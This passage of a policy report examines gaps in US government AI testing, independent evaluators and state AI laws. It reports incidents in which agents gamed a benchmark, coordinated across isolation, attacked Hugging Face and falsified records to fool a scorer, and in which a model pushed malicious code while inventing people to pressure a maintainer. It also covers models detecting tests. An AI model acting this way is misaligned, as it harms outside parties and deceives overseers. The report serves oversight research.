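Hackenburg's team measured how persuasive a model is once an argument starts, while Velez and colleagues measured how often arguments start in ordinary use. Neither number is an election forecast. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people have firm views, which should have made persuasion easier, but they also gave the model mild instructions and did not train it to persuade, as a determined company could. They suggest independent audits that repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and check for politically slanted changes in its answers.

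Universities can do most testing of political persuasion without the government. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four American companies in experiments with 19,145 people. It found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements and that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. Of all the tests missing from government, this may be the one whose absence has harmed the public least so far. But academics lack access to a company's private instructions to its model, which would reveal a covert campaign before anyone had to detect its effects. The twelve-week design could also be used to study emotional reliance, by measuring loneliness or time spent with friends instead of a policy view.

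### The Hugging Face break-in

The UK institute, AISI, calls testing how a model behaves "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what it can do. In July 2026, two accidents produced more evidence about how models behave than staged tests had.

The larger one happened at OpenAI. Two METR staff members and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at the company, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they found. OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark in which each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and return a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a shared system for installing software, and used that system as a message board.

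About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked, though early coverage, such as The Decoder's, described it as an attempt to steal the solutions. The agents could already produce correct flags, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, a check that OpenAI had not built.

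The agents also worked on falsifying their own records. METR found faked entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, all of them small trials. According to their written reasoning, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than a human reader. They recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined the attack anyway, partly because they were inclined to help other agents.

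A test of cyber capability would count much of this as skill. It would also probably run one agent at a time, and some of the worst behavior came from agents cooperating. Agents risked ruining their own tasks to gather information for the others, and a few coordinators assigned work to hundreds of others. To see that behavior, testers have to run many agents together and read what they wrote to each other.

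METR's account has limits that a public investigator with legal powers might not have had to accept. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove nonpublic information, though METR reported that the company had taken out nothing important without saying so. METR could not run the main model involved, and it relied on AI tools to read most of the transcripts. The agreed questions left out the two that matter most for the next model: how training had produced the behavior, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

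### The Mythos 5 incident and its replay

The UK institute had its own accident later that month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off, as was normal in such tests. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, about one in five.

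In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed, but it also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed. The institute had not told the agent to leave real people alone, as it had not thought this necessary for a model with alignment training.

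The institute then investigated whether the model had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary that the model used to keep track of its work, as it stood just before the attack. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. One set of copies of the model then continued the task, with software imitating the internet so that nobody could be hurt. The researchers asked another set directly whether an attack would be within the rules.

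After about four additions, the copies that were asked about the attack usually answered that it would harm a real person and was out of scope. The copies doing the task still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK," 3 of 25 copies still attacked. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

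This is a problem for any test that relies on interviewing the model. An examiner who asked Mythos 5 the right questions would have been reassured. Reading its reasoning would have been of limited help, because the model often reasoned its way into the attack. For example, it concluded that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. A monitor that trusted this reasoning would conclude that the model was attacking a simulated target, as it was supposed to do.

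### Models that recognize tests

One newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, made no attacks in the replay. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations are improved training and evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues thought awareness might explain part of the improvement, because Opus 5.5 more often reasoned that someone might be checking its alignment. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognized simulations too often for them to trust its results.

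A good score is hard to interpret when a model can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars once passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and cut pollution during it. Outside researchers found out by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI is checking how models behave in real use. Federal testers have little access to such evidence because their agreements cover models but not customers' conversations.

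People stopped the agents in both July incidents, so neither was a full loss of control. The UK institute ended its runs within an hour of the alert, though the behavior had begun three days earlier. OpenAI's agents had been active for several days before Hugging Face cut them off. The incidents show that capable agents will act against their operators' wishes and hide some of what they do, and that the operators may be slow to notice.

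### Biological and chemical weapons

The Center does have a mandate to test for biological and chemical risks, but the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, called the focus on cyber understandable but noted that the order does not explain which factors will determine whether a model is covered.

The Center can test a model's knowledge of pathogens through its agreements with companies, but a high score does not make the model a covered frontier model or trigger the 30-day review. If a company let its agreement lapse, the federal government would not separately request a biological test.

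Another gap is specialized biological models, which learn from protein or gene sequences instead of ordinary text. Some are free to download. Biden's order set a much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and Trump's order has no equivalent.

The UK institute still publishes on this subject. In October 2026 it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of downloadable protein models made them safer and left their other abilities largely intact, though the protection might not survive retraining. It also studied whether AI coding agents could rebuild a restricted biological tool from its published description. If they could, the case for restricting access to the tool would be weaker. Neither report explains how to make a weapon, and both are useful to developers deciding what to release. They suggest that the Center could publish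 some of its biological work without much danger.

### A rare fault and a short test

A dangerous model could pass through the present system, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the secret threshold is 60 out of 100 cyber tasks. Model A solves 70 and is honest. Model B solves 50, but in 1 task out of 10,000 it deceives its supervisor by claiming to have done work it hasn't. Only A becomes a covered frontier model, so the framework gives the government early access to A for up to 30 days but none to B.

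One deception in 10,000 sounds negligible. If B's customers give it a million tasks a day, it deceives about 100 of them daily.

Now suppose testers examine B anyway. If each run is independent, the chance of seeing at least one deception in n runs is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

For a 95 percent chance, n has to be ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999), which is about 29,956. Dividing 3 by the fault rate gives nearly the same answer.

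| Runs | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
|---|---|
| 122 (the size of the UK exercise) | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

A team with 30 days would have to complete 1,000 runs a day. That is feasible for short tasks that software can check, but it would be expensive for the long, difficult jobs in which Mythos 5 went wrong. The testers would also have to recognize the deception. If their detector missed half the cases, they would need about 60,000 runs in total.

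Evaluation awareness increases the number of runs testers need. If B recognizes nine tests out of ten and is always honest in those, its rate of dishonesty under testing falls to 1 in 100,000, and the testers need about 300,000 runs. If it recognizes every test and is always honest in them, no number of runs will reveal the dishonesty.

Secrecy matters here because a clean result means little unless the reader knows how many runs produced it. If testers see no deception in 1,000 runs, they can say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 330, so the model could still have a fault thirty times as common as B's. An official who hears only that the model passed can't do this arithmetic, which anyone could do from a published report. Secrecy also prevents separate teams from combining their results. Three teams with 10,000 runs each have a 63 percent chance of catching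 B individually and a 95 percent chance together, provided that a team that sees something tells the others.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth, from January 2026, until August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, a scale of records that no government tester has. It looked more closely at 9.2 million of them and found no other cases as serious.

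Testers can find rare faults in fewer runs by creating the conditions that bring them out. If impossible tasks raised B's rate of deception to 1 in 100, 299 runs would be enough. At the rate Mythos 5 misbehaved in the UK exercise, 13 runs would have been enough. Testers now know to start with impossible tasks because METR and the UK institute published their findings. A team working only from classified results would have had to discover this itself.

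### How much the gaps matter

Defenders of the narrower mandate can argue that companies, universities and the UK institute already cover these questions. They are largely right about persuasion and model behavior, where nearly all the evidence above comes from those sources. A government tester would not necessarily have done better, since the UK institute is itself a government tester and took three days to notice an attack in its own test.

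But the companies' coverage depends on what they choose to look for. Anthropic's own search missed its fourth incident, which the company found only while gathering transcripts to share with METR for an outside review. METR's investigation at OpenAI covered only the questions the two had agreed on. There is less research on children and emotional reliance, and the best data on these subjects belong to companies whose income depends on people continuing to use their products.

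Another reply is that a laboratory should not rule on harms that involve values. COMPAS illustrates the difficulty. Its developer answered ProPublica by arguing that a given score meant the same risk for defendants of every race. Both sides could be right. Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 defendants, 500 people in the first and 200 in the second go on to reoffend. A tool catches 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. It will then wrongly flag 200 of the 500 people in the first group who do not reoffend, or 40 percent, but only 80 of the 800 in the second, or 10 percent. Unless the tool is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate, these three rates cannot all be equal across the groups, and somebody has to choose which should be.

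That choice belongs to legislatures and courts, but they first need someone to measure the error rates, which doesn't require a view on which is fairer. Federal testing has also already involved values, since the Center scored models on their agreement with Communist Party talking points. The objection is strongest for political persuasion. A White House that receives informal reports from the Center could use a test of political slant against a company it disliked, which is a good reason to leave that subject to universities. The objection is weaker for deception by a model, because hardly anyone wants an assistant that lies about whether it finished the job.

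The strongest counterargument is that security testing catches the worst cases anyway. A model has to be very capable to do great damage, and the models behind both July incidents were good enough at hacking that a cyber threshold would probably cover them. The UK institute found Mythos 5's behavior in a cyber test. NSA staff may see similar behavior if they read transcripts carefully.

Testers would have to be looking for such behavior, however. The UK institute's cyber test scored progress on a hacking challenge, and Mythos 5 drew attention only because of a security alert about unusual network traffic. The institute has since tightened internet access, which is right for safety but makes another accidental discovery less likely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that officials should consider what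 a criminal could ask of a capable model, and also what the model will do with a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfect limits. The order does not require anyone to consider the second question.

The federal review can also come too late, because it is tied to a developer's plan to give a model to trusted partners. A model can do harm while it is still inside the company, and one that the company never plans to release may not reach the reviewers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, and the main model involved was an internal one.

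## How independent evaluators and foreign institutes responded

Since June 2026, Americans have had to rely on Britain for published government tests of American models. The UK institute, like its US counterpart, dropped "safety" from its name, but it still publishes and still tests how models behave. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting private evaluators work inside their offices, with access to training records that no federal tester is known to have seen.

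### The UK institute since its renaming

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US Commerce Department made a similar change four months later, which left discrimination by AI systems outside the testers' remit in both countries.

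The British change was smaller in practice. AISI still describes its work as "AI safety and security research," and the list of publications kept by AISI includes many subjects that the US government has published no tests on:

- RepliBench, a benchmark for whether models can replicate themselves without human help (spring 2025)
- a study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters (September 2025)
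- a method for measuring how much models help with fraud and cybercrime (early 2026)
- a paper on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which found that it depends on how users phrase their questions (April 2026)
- a test in five languages of whether AI systems admit to being AI when people ask (June 2026)
- an evaluation of how often GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, tampers without permission with software that other people rely on (September 2026).

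GPT-6 Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models, though the result is somewhat uncertain because it often recognizes simulations. This was a propensity evaluation of a named American model. The closest the US government has come to publishing one is the Center's study of cheating on tests.

In July 2026 the institute also estimated that two downloadable Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Center had estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind in overall capability. These estimates measure different things, but anyone can compare them because both governments published their work.

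The UK institute has about eight times the Center's budget, so it can cover more subjects. It also funds outside researchers. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, and new partners brought the program's total funding to £27 million. NSF's closest equivalent stopped taking applications in January 2024.

### The Zero Energy cyber range

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network simulated by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI reported that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

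The institute then built harder ranges, and on December 1 it published results from the hardest, called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, so a model has to find a route the builders did not intend. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) adds that the institute worked on the range for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

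| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which implies with 95 percent confidence that it would solve this range at least 78 percent of the time. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviors the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

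The institute ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real security team would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical attack by GPT-6.2 Astra. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended, which may have made the range easier. The error is a reason not to treat the success rate as an estimate for real companies, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the jump in ability between models looks real.

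The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical," a threshold the company uses for dangerous cyber capability. Outsiders can rarely check such ratings. The NCSC also published a warning to all organizations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

The NSA's classified benchmark measures the same kind of capability. A hospital that isn't among the government's trusted partners will not see the benchmark's results, even though it has to decide how much to spend on defense. The British figures on success, time and cost would help it decide without revealing how to carry out an attack. The US government could probably publish similar figures without giving away its test questions.

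Zero Energy is already too easy to rank the strongest models by success rate, though the institute can still compare their speed and cost. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the private AI security company Irregular, reports results from the company's FrontierCyber test, in which models try to attack real software and hardware. That test is still hard enough to distinguish them. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any at the highest level, "Elite."

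### The international network

The US government hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 and chaired the group. The members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain now coordinates it. The new name refers to methods instead of a purpose, which makes it easier for a US administration that avoids the word "safety" to remain a member. Some members still use the word, including Australia, whose AI Safety Institute signed an agreement with the UK institute in May 2026 to share research and work on evaluation methods.

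The network's joint exercises have covered subjects outside the Center's narrower mandate. One exercise, which AISI described in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information as well as cybersecurity threats. The members later focused on agreeing how to run evaluations, including at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

The US government still takes part in some of this work. In early 2026 the Center and foreign institutes jointly published practices for measuring AI. In July the Center and the UK institute released a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that the model trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. The assessment came about six weeks after White House officials reportedly told the Center to pause its public reports, so the pause did not prevent it from publishing on a Chinese model, at least at first.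 The two institutes have not published a joint evaluation of an American model since their test of o1 in December 2024.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators often got a model only at the end of its development, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is inadequate:

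- A model can do serious harm while only its developer is using it.
- Many risks depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model does not examine.
- Models can recognize tests.

The Hugging Face break-in is an example of the first problem, which the federal review under Executive Order 14409 does not solve either.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work.

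Anthropic gives six METR employees equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), though it can require narrow redactions of sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

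A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the arrangement could not work because METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

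The comparison with banking is too generous, because a bank supervisor works for an agency that can punish the bank, and the bank can't remove the supervisor. But Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR cannot be a meaningful check. If Anthropic ended METR's access after a critical report, customers, investors and legislators would notice. METR also publishes findings that are awkward for Anthropic. In November it reported on how much the company was using AI to speed up developing new models, which raised concern that leading companies were close to having AI build more powerful AI by itself.

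Access alone does not guarantee good findings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. Outsiders cannot repeat METR's work at Anthropic because they cannot see the same records, so they have to trust six people's reading of them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access." The program OpenAI announced on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. Each of the four assessors has its own subject and terms. The table lists these, based on the assessors' announcements and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

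| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some publication |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
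| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

None of the four has an open-ended right to investigate. METR seems to have the most freedom, but only within the training run it agreed on with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff can ask for more access and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI must also approve each staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

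The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the deal.

Two restrictions could keep important findings from the public. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which included the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it would report the problem in full to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public would not hear about it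 from Transluce.

Transluce is accepting no money for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and office space. Goodfire's position is more awkward because, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire may do that work very well, but OpenAI is not getting a fully independent audit from a company it considered buying.

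Other researchers objected to the limits on assessors' conversations with OpenAI staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to speak with employees and that none could read the company's internal chat (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee outside a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

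The rule about employees looks like the most damaging restriction. The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. An employee with a similar warning could not now discuss it properly with Apollo without the company knowing first.

Mowshowitz welcomed the program because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

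### Private evaluators and government testers compared

Private evaluators and government testers depend on different people. The table compares two of the private arrangements with the two government institutes.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | The Center | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides on access | Anthropic | OpenAI | The company, by agreement | The company, by agreement |
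| Provides resources | Anthropic provides workspace and equipment | OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace, but no fee | Congress | British government |
| Can hold back findings | Anthropic, by narrow redaction | OpenAI, by redaction and a bar on internal-only models | The administration | British government |
| Can legally compel access | No | No | No | No |

A government tester is more independent of the companies than a private evaluator is, because its staff keep their jobs if OpenAI dislikes a report and it doesn't need to win the next contract. But politicians have found the Center easy to silence. White House officials can't order METR or Transluce to stop publishing, which matters when those officials are feuding with one AI company and have a safety pact with six.

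Evaluators can partly protect themselves from company influence. SecureBio asks some commercial developers to cover its costs and refuses money in other cases. It discloses any funding in its public reports, never makes payment depend on the results, and keeps control of its analysis, though developers see its reports before publication. These rules help prevent developers from paying for favorable findings, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to phrase its findings gently, even if nobody asks it to.

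Rost uses a test from political theory in which accountability requires that outsiders can observe what an organization does, that a competent body can make it justify itself, and that this body can impose consequences. Embedded assessors have greatly improved observation. Transluce's direct line to a board committee partly meets the second requirement, because directors can demand an explanation from executives. The private evaluators cannot impose consequences and the Center never could, though the Commerce Department showed with its export directive against Anthropic that another part of the government can.

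### New auditors

AVERI, a new nonprofit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants these informal arrangements to become a profession like financial auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as one in which outsiders with secure access to nonpublic information rigorously check a company's safety and security claims and practices. It sorts audits into four levels of assurance. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information the company gives them. At the second, they see more nonpublic material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they can rule out any significant deception by the company.

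They judged that the best practice in January 2026 reached only the first level. They recommended the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies and considered the top two not yet technically or organizationally feasible. METR's work at Anthropic and the OpenAI pilots seem to fall between the first and second levels. The assessors see far more than earlier evaluators did, but most of them look at only one part of a company, which the company chooses.

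The proposal would cover more kinds of harm than federal testing does. Its four categories are misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security, and social effects, such as people becoming addicted to AI or getting its help to harm themselves.

Brundage and colleagues propose a system of private auditing with safeguards against the influence companies could have over auditors they pay. These include compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and new ways of paying auditors. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one that inspects American accounting firms. The government would have a role in approving that body's standards.

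Many of the contributors work for organizations that would perform these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the idea's success. But one contributor is Dean Ball, who had argued for a narrower federal mandate and organized the AI Action Plan. The paper notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it, but Ball's participation suggests that someone can favor a government tester with a narrow mandate and also want outsiders to examine a much wider range of risks.

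### Safety research under a security label

If governments prefer the word "security," researchers have a reason to describe safety problems as security problems. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) offers some evidence that this happens. For the paper, researchers from Irregular, the think tank RAND and other organizations asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere which AI security work mattered most.

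A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI, clearly a security subject, ranked first in importance. Some lower-ranked items cover problems that safety researchers have long studied under other names. The ninth is mathematical proof that a system cannot take certain dangerous or "unaligned" actions, such as copying itself or its data out of the company without permission, and the tenth is a framework for managing the risks of autonomous agents. The fifth item on a separate list of the most cost-effective projects is studying "AI self-attacks," a form of loss of control, described in hacking terms, in which an advanced system attacks the computers that run it.

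One contributor is Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to contain models that may be working against their developers. This research has always borrowed from security because it treats the model as a possible insider threat. The overlap is therefore partly genuine, and the agenda does not prove that anyone relabeled their work to please Washington. The agenda also discloses that Irregular sells some of the services it recommends, so the company had commercial reasons to call the subject security.

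The UK institute's grants and research labels are mixed evidence of a shift from safety to security. In October 2024 it invited proposals for research on "systemic AI safety," with up to £200,000 available for each. In April 2025, after its renaming, it announced 20 winners under the headline "Strengthening AI resilience," though it still called the awards safety grants. It also lists its studies of misaligned models under "Red Team," a term from military and security work. But it called its largest grant program the Alignment Project, so researchers could seek British funding without presenting alignment work as cybersecurity.

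Relabeling research on deception and loss of control as security work probably does it little harm. A test that catches a model sabotaging its developer's code works the same way whether researchers describe the model in a grant application as misaligned or as an insider threat. The label may even bring in security experts who know how attackers hide. Researchers who study discrimination or children's emotional reliance on chatbots have a harder time because their subjects don't fit the label. None of the ten most important priorities in the agenda by Gekker and colleagues concerns either subject.

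### How far this can replace federal testing

Outside evaluators now do more work on deception and other misbehavior by models than the federal government ever published. METR can search the records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce can read many transcripts along with the models' unedited reasoning. This access helps evaluators find rare faults because they can search existing transcripts instead of paying for tens of thousands of new test runs.

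Private evaluators can't fully replace federal work on weapons. Energy Department scientists and the NSA know things about nuclear devices, pathogens and state-backed hackers that they cannot share with a nonprofit. Private evaluators can test whether a model answers published chemistry questions correctly, but they may miss the one piece of advice that a weapons expert would recognize as the hard part. The UK institute comes closer because it can consult British security agencies, as it did for Zero Energy. But its first duty is to the British public, and the NSA doesn't have to tell the institute or American readers whether the NSA's results match the institute's.

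Everyday harms remain the largest gap. SecureBio studies biological risks, while METR and Apollo focus on how models behave when they work on their own. Transluce lists child safety among its research subjects, but its pilot at OpenAI is about alignment tests. The British government removed bias from its institute's remit. None of these new arrangements clearly covers discrimination, even though testing for it would require no secret information and relatively little money.

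Private evaluators' access depends on the companies' goodwill, but so did the 2024 federal tests, and so do the Center's current agreements. Anthropic's terms with METR are better for the public than the Center's in one respect, because METR can publish. The weakness of voluntary testing is that the most careful companies are the most likely to agree to it. A developer with something to hide can decline, limit the scope or let an agreement lapse, and neither METR nor the UK institute can stop it. Only a law can make audits compulsory, and some states have begun to pass such laws.

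## State laws and proposals to restore public testing

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The laws make companies disclose their own testing, and from 2028 Illinois will also require an outside audit, but none of them requires the state to test models itself. They therefore replace the reporting rules in Biden's revoked order more than they replace the AI Safety Institute's published tests.

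### What the three laws require

The laws are mainly about catastrophic risk. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
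- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or assault, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 follows the other two laws closely.

This covers more than the NSA's benchmark, which measures only cyber capability, but far fewer harms than Biden's order listed. It excludes discrimination and harm that builds up across many conversations. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people separately and 60 of them died, the deaths would not count, because no single incident would have killed more than 50 people.

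| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services, attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services, attorney general | Independent auditor, attorney general |
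| What the public sees | Safety frameworks, reports on new models | The same, plus the office's annual reports | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, audit results |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model is dangerous and what it does about the danger, as well as a report with each new model. These reports summarize the company's risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* reports that the company must also send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from its internal use of models every three months. That duty applies even before a model's release, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened, but these assessments aren't public.

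Under SB 53, AI companies' reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. The law doesn't give the office models to test, so it depends on companies to notice and describe their own problems. The law forbids companies to lie about catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek fines.

New York's new office may become a stronger check because it can write rules. Government Technology reported that the office will "assess" large developers and issue annual reports, but the act's published summaries don't indicate that this includes testing models. The office does belong to a department that already examines banks and insurers, so its colleagues know how to inspect reluctant companies.

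Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, and violators face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The White House accord of September 2026 also recommends outside auditors, but companies face no fine for ignoring it.

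The Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own plan, so the audit is most useful for catching companies that write good plans and ignore them. The auditor should find out if a company skips a biological weapons test that it promised to run before each release. But if the company promises only a weak test and runs it, the auditor can truthfully report that it complied.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard some of the definitions are to apply. In New York, loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and the attack by 700 agents hurt nobody. A model's deception of its developer also counts if it is meant to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, happens outside a test designed to provoke deception, and shows a materially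 higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to fool a scorer during a hacking test, so a regulator could argue that this category fits, but OpenAI could reply that a scorer isn't a safety control. A reporting law should make it clearer whether such an attack must be reported.

### California's suit against OpenAI

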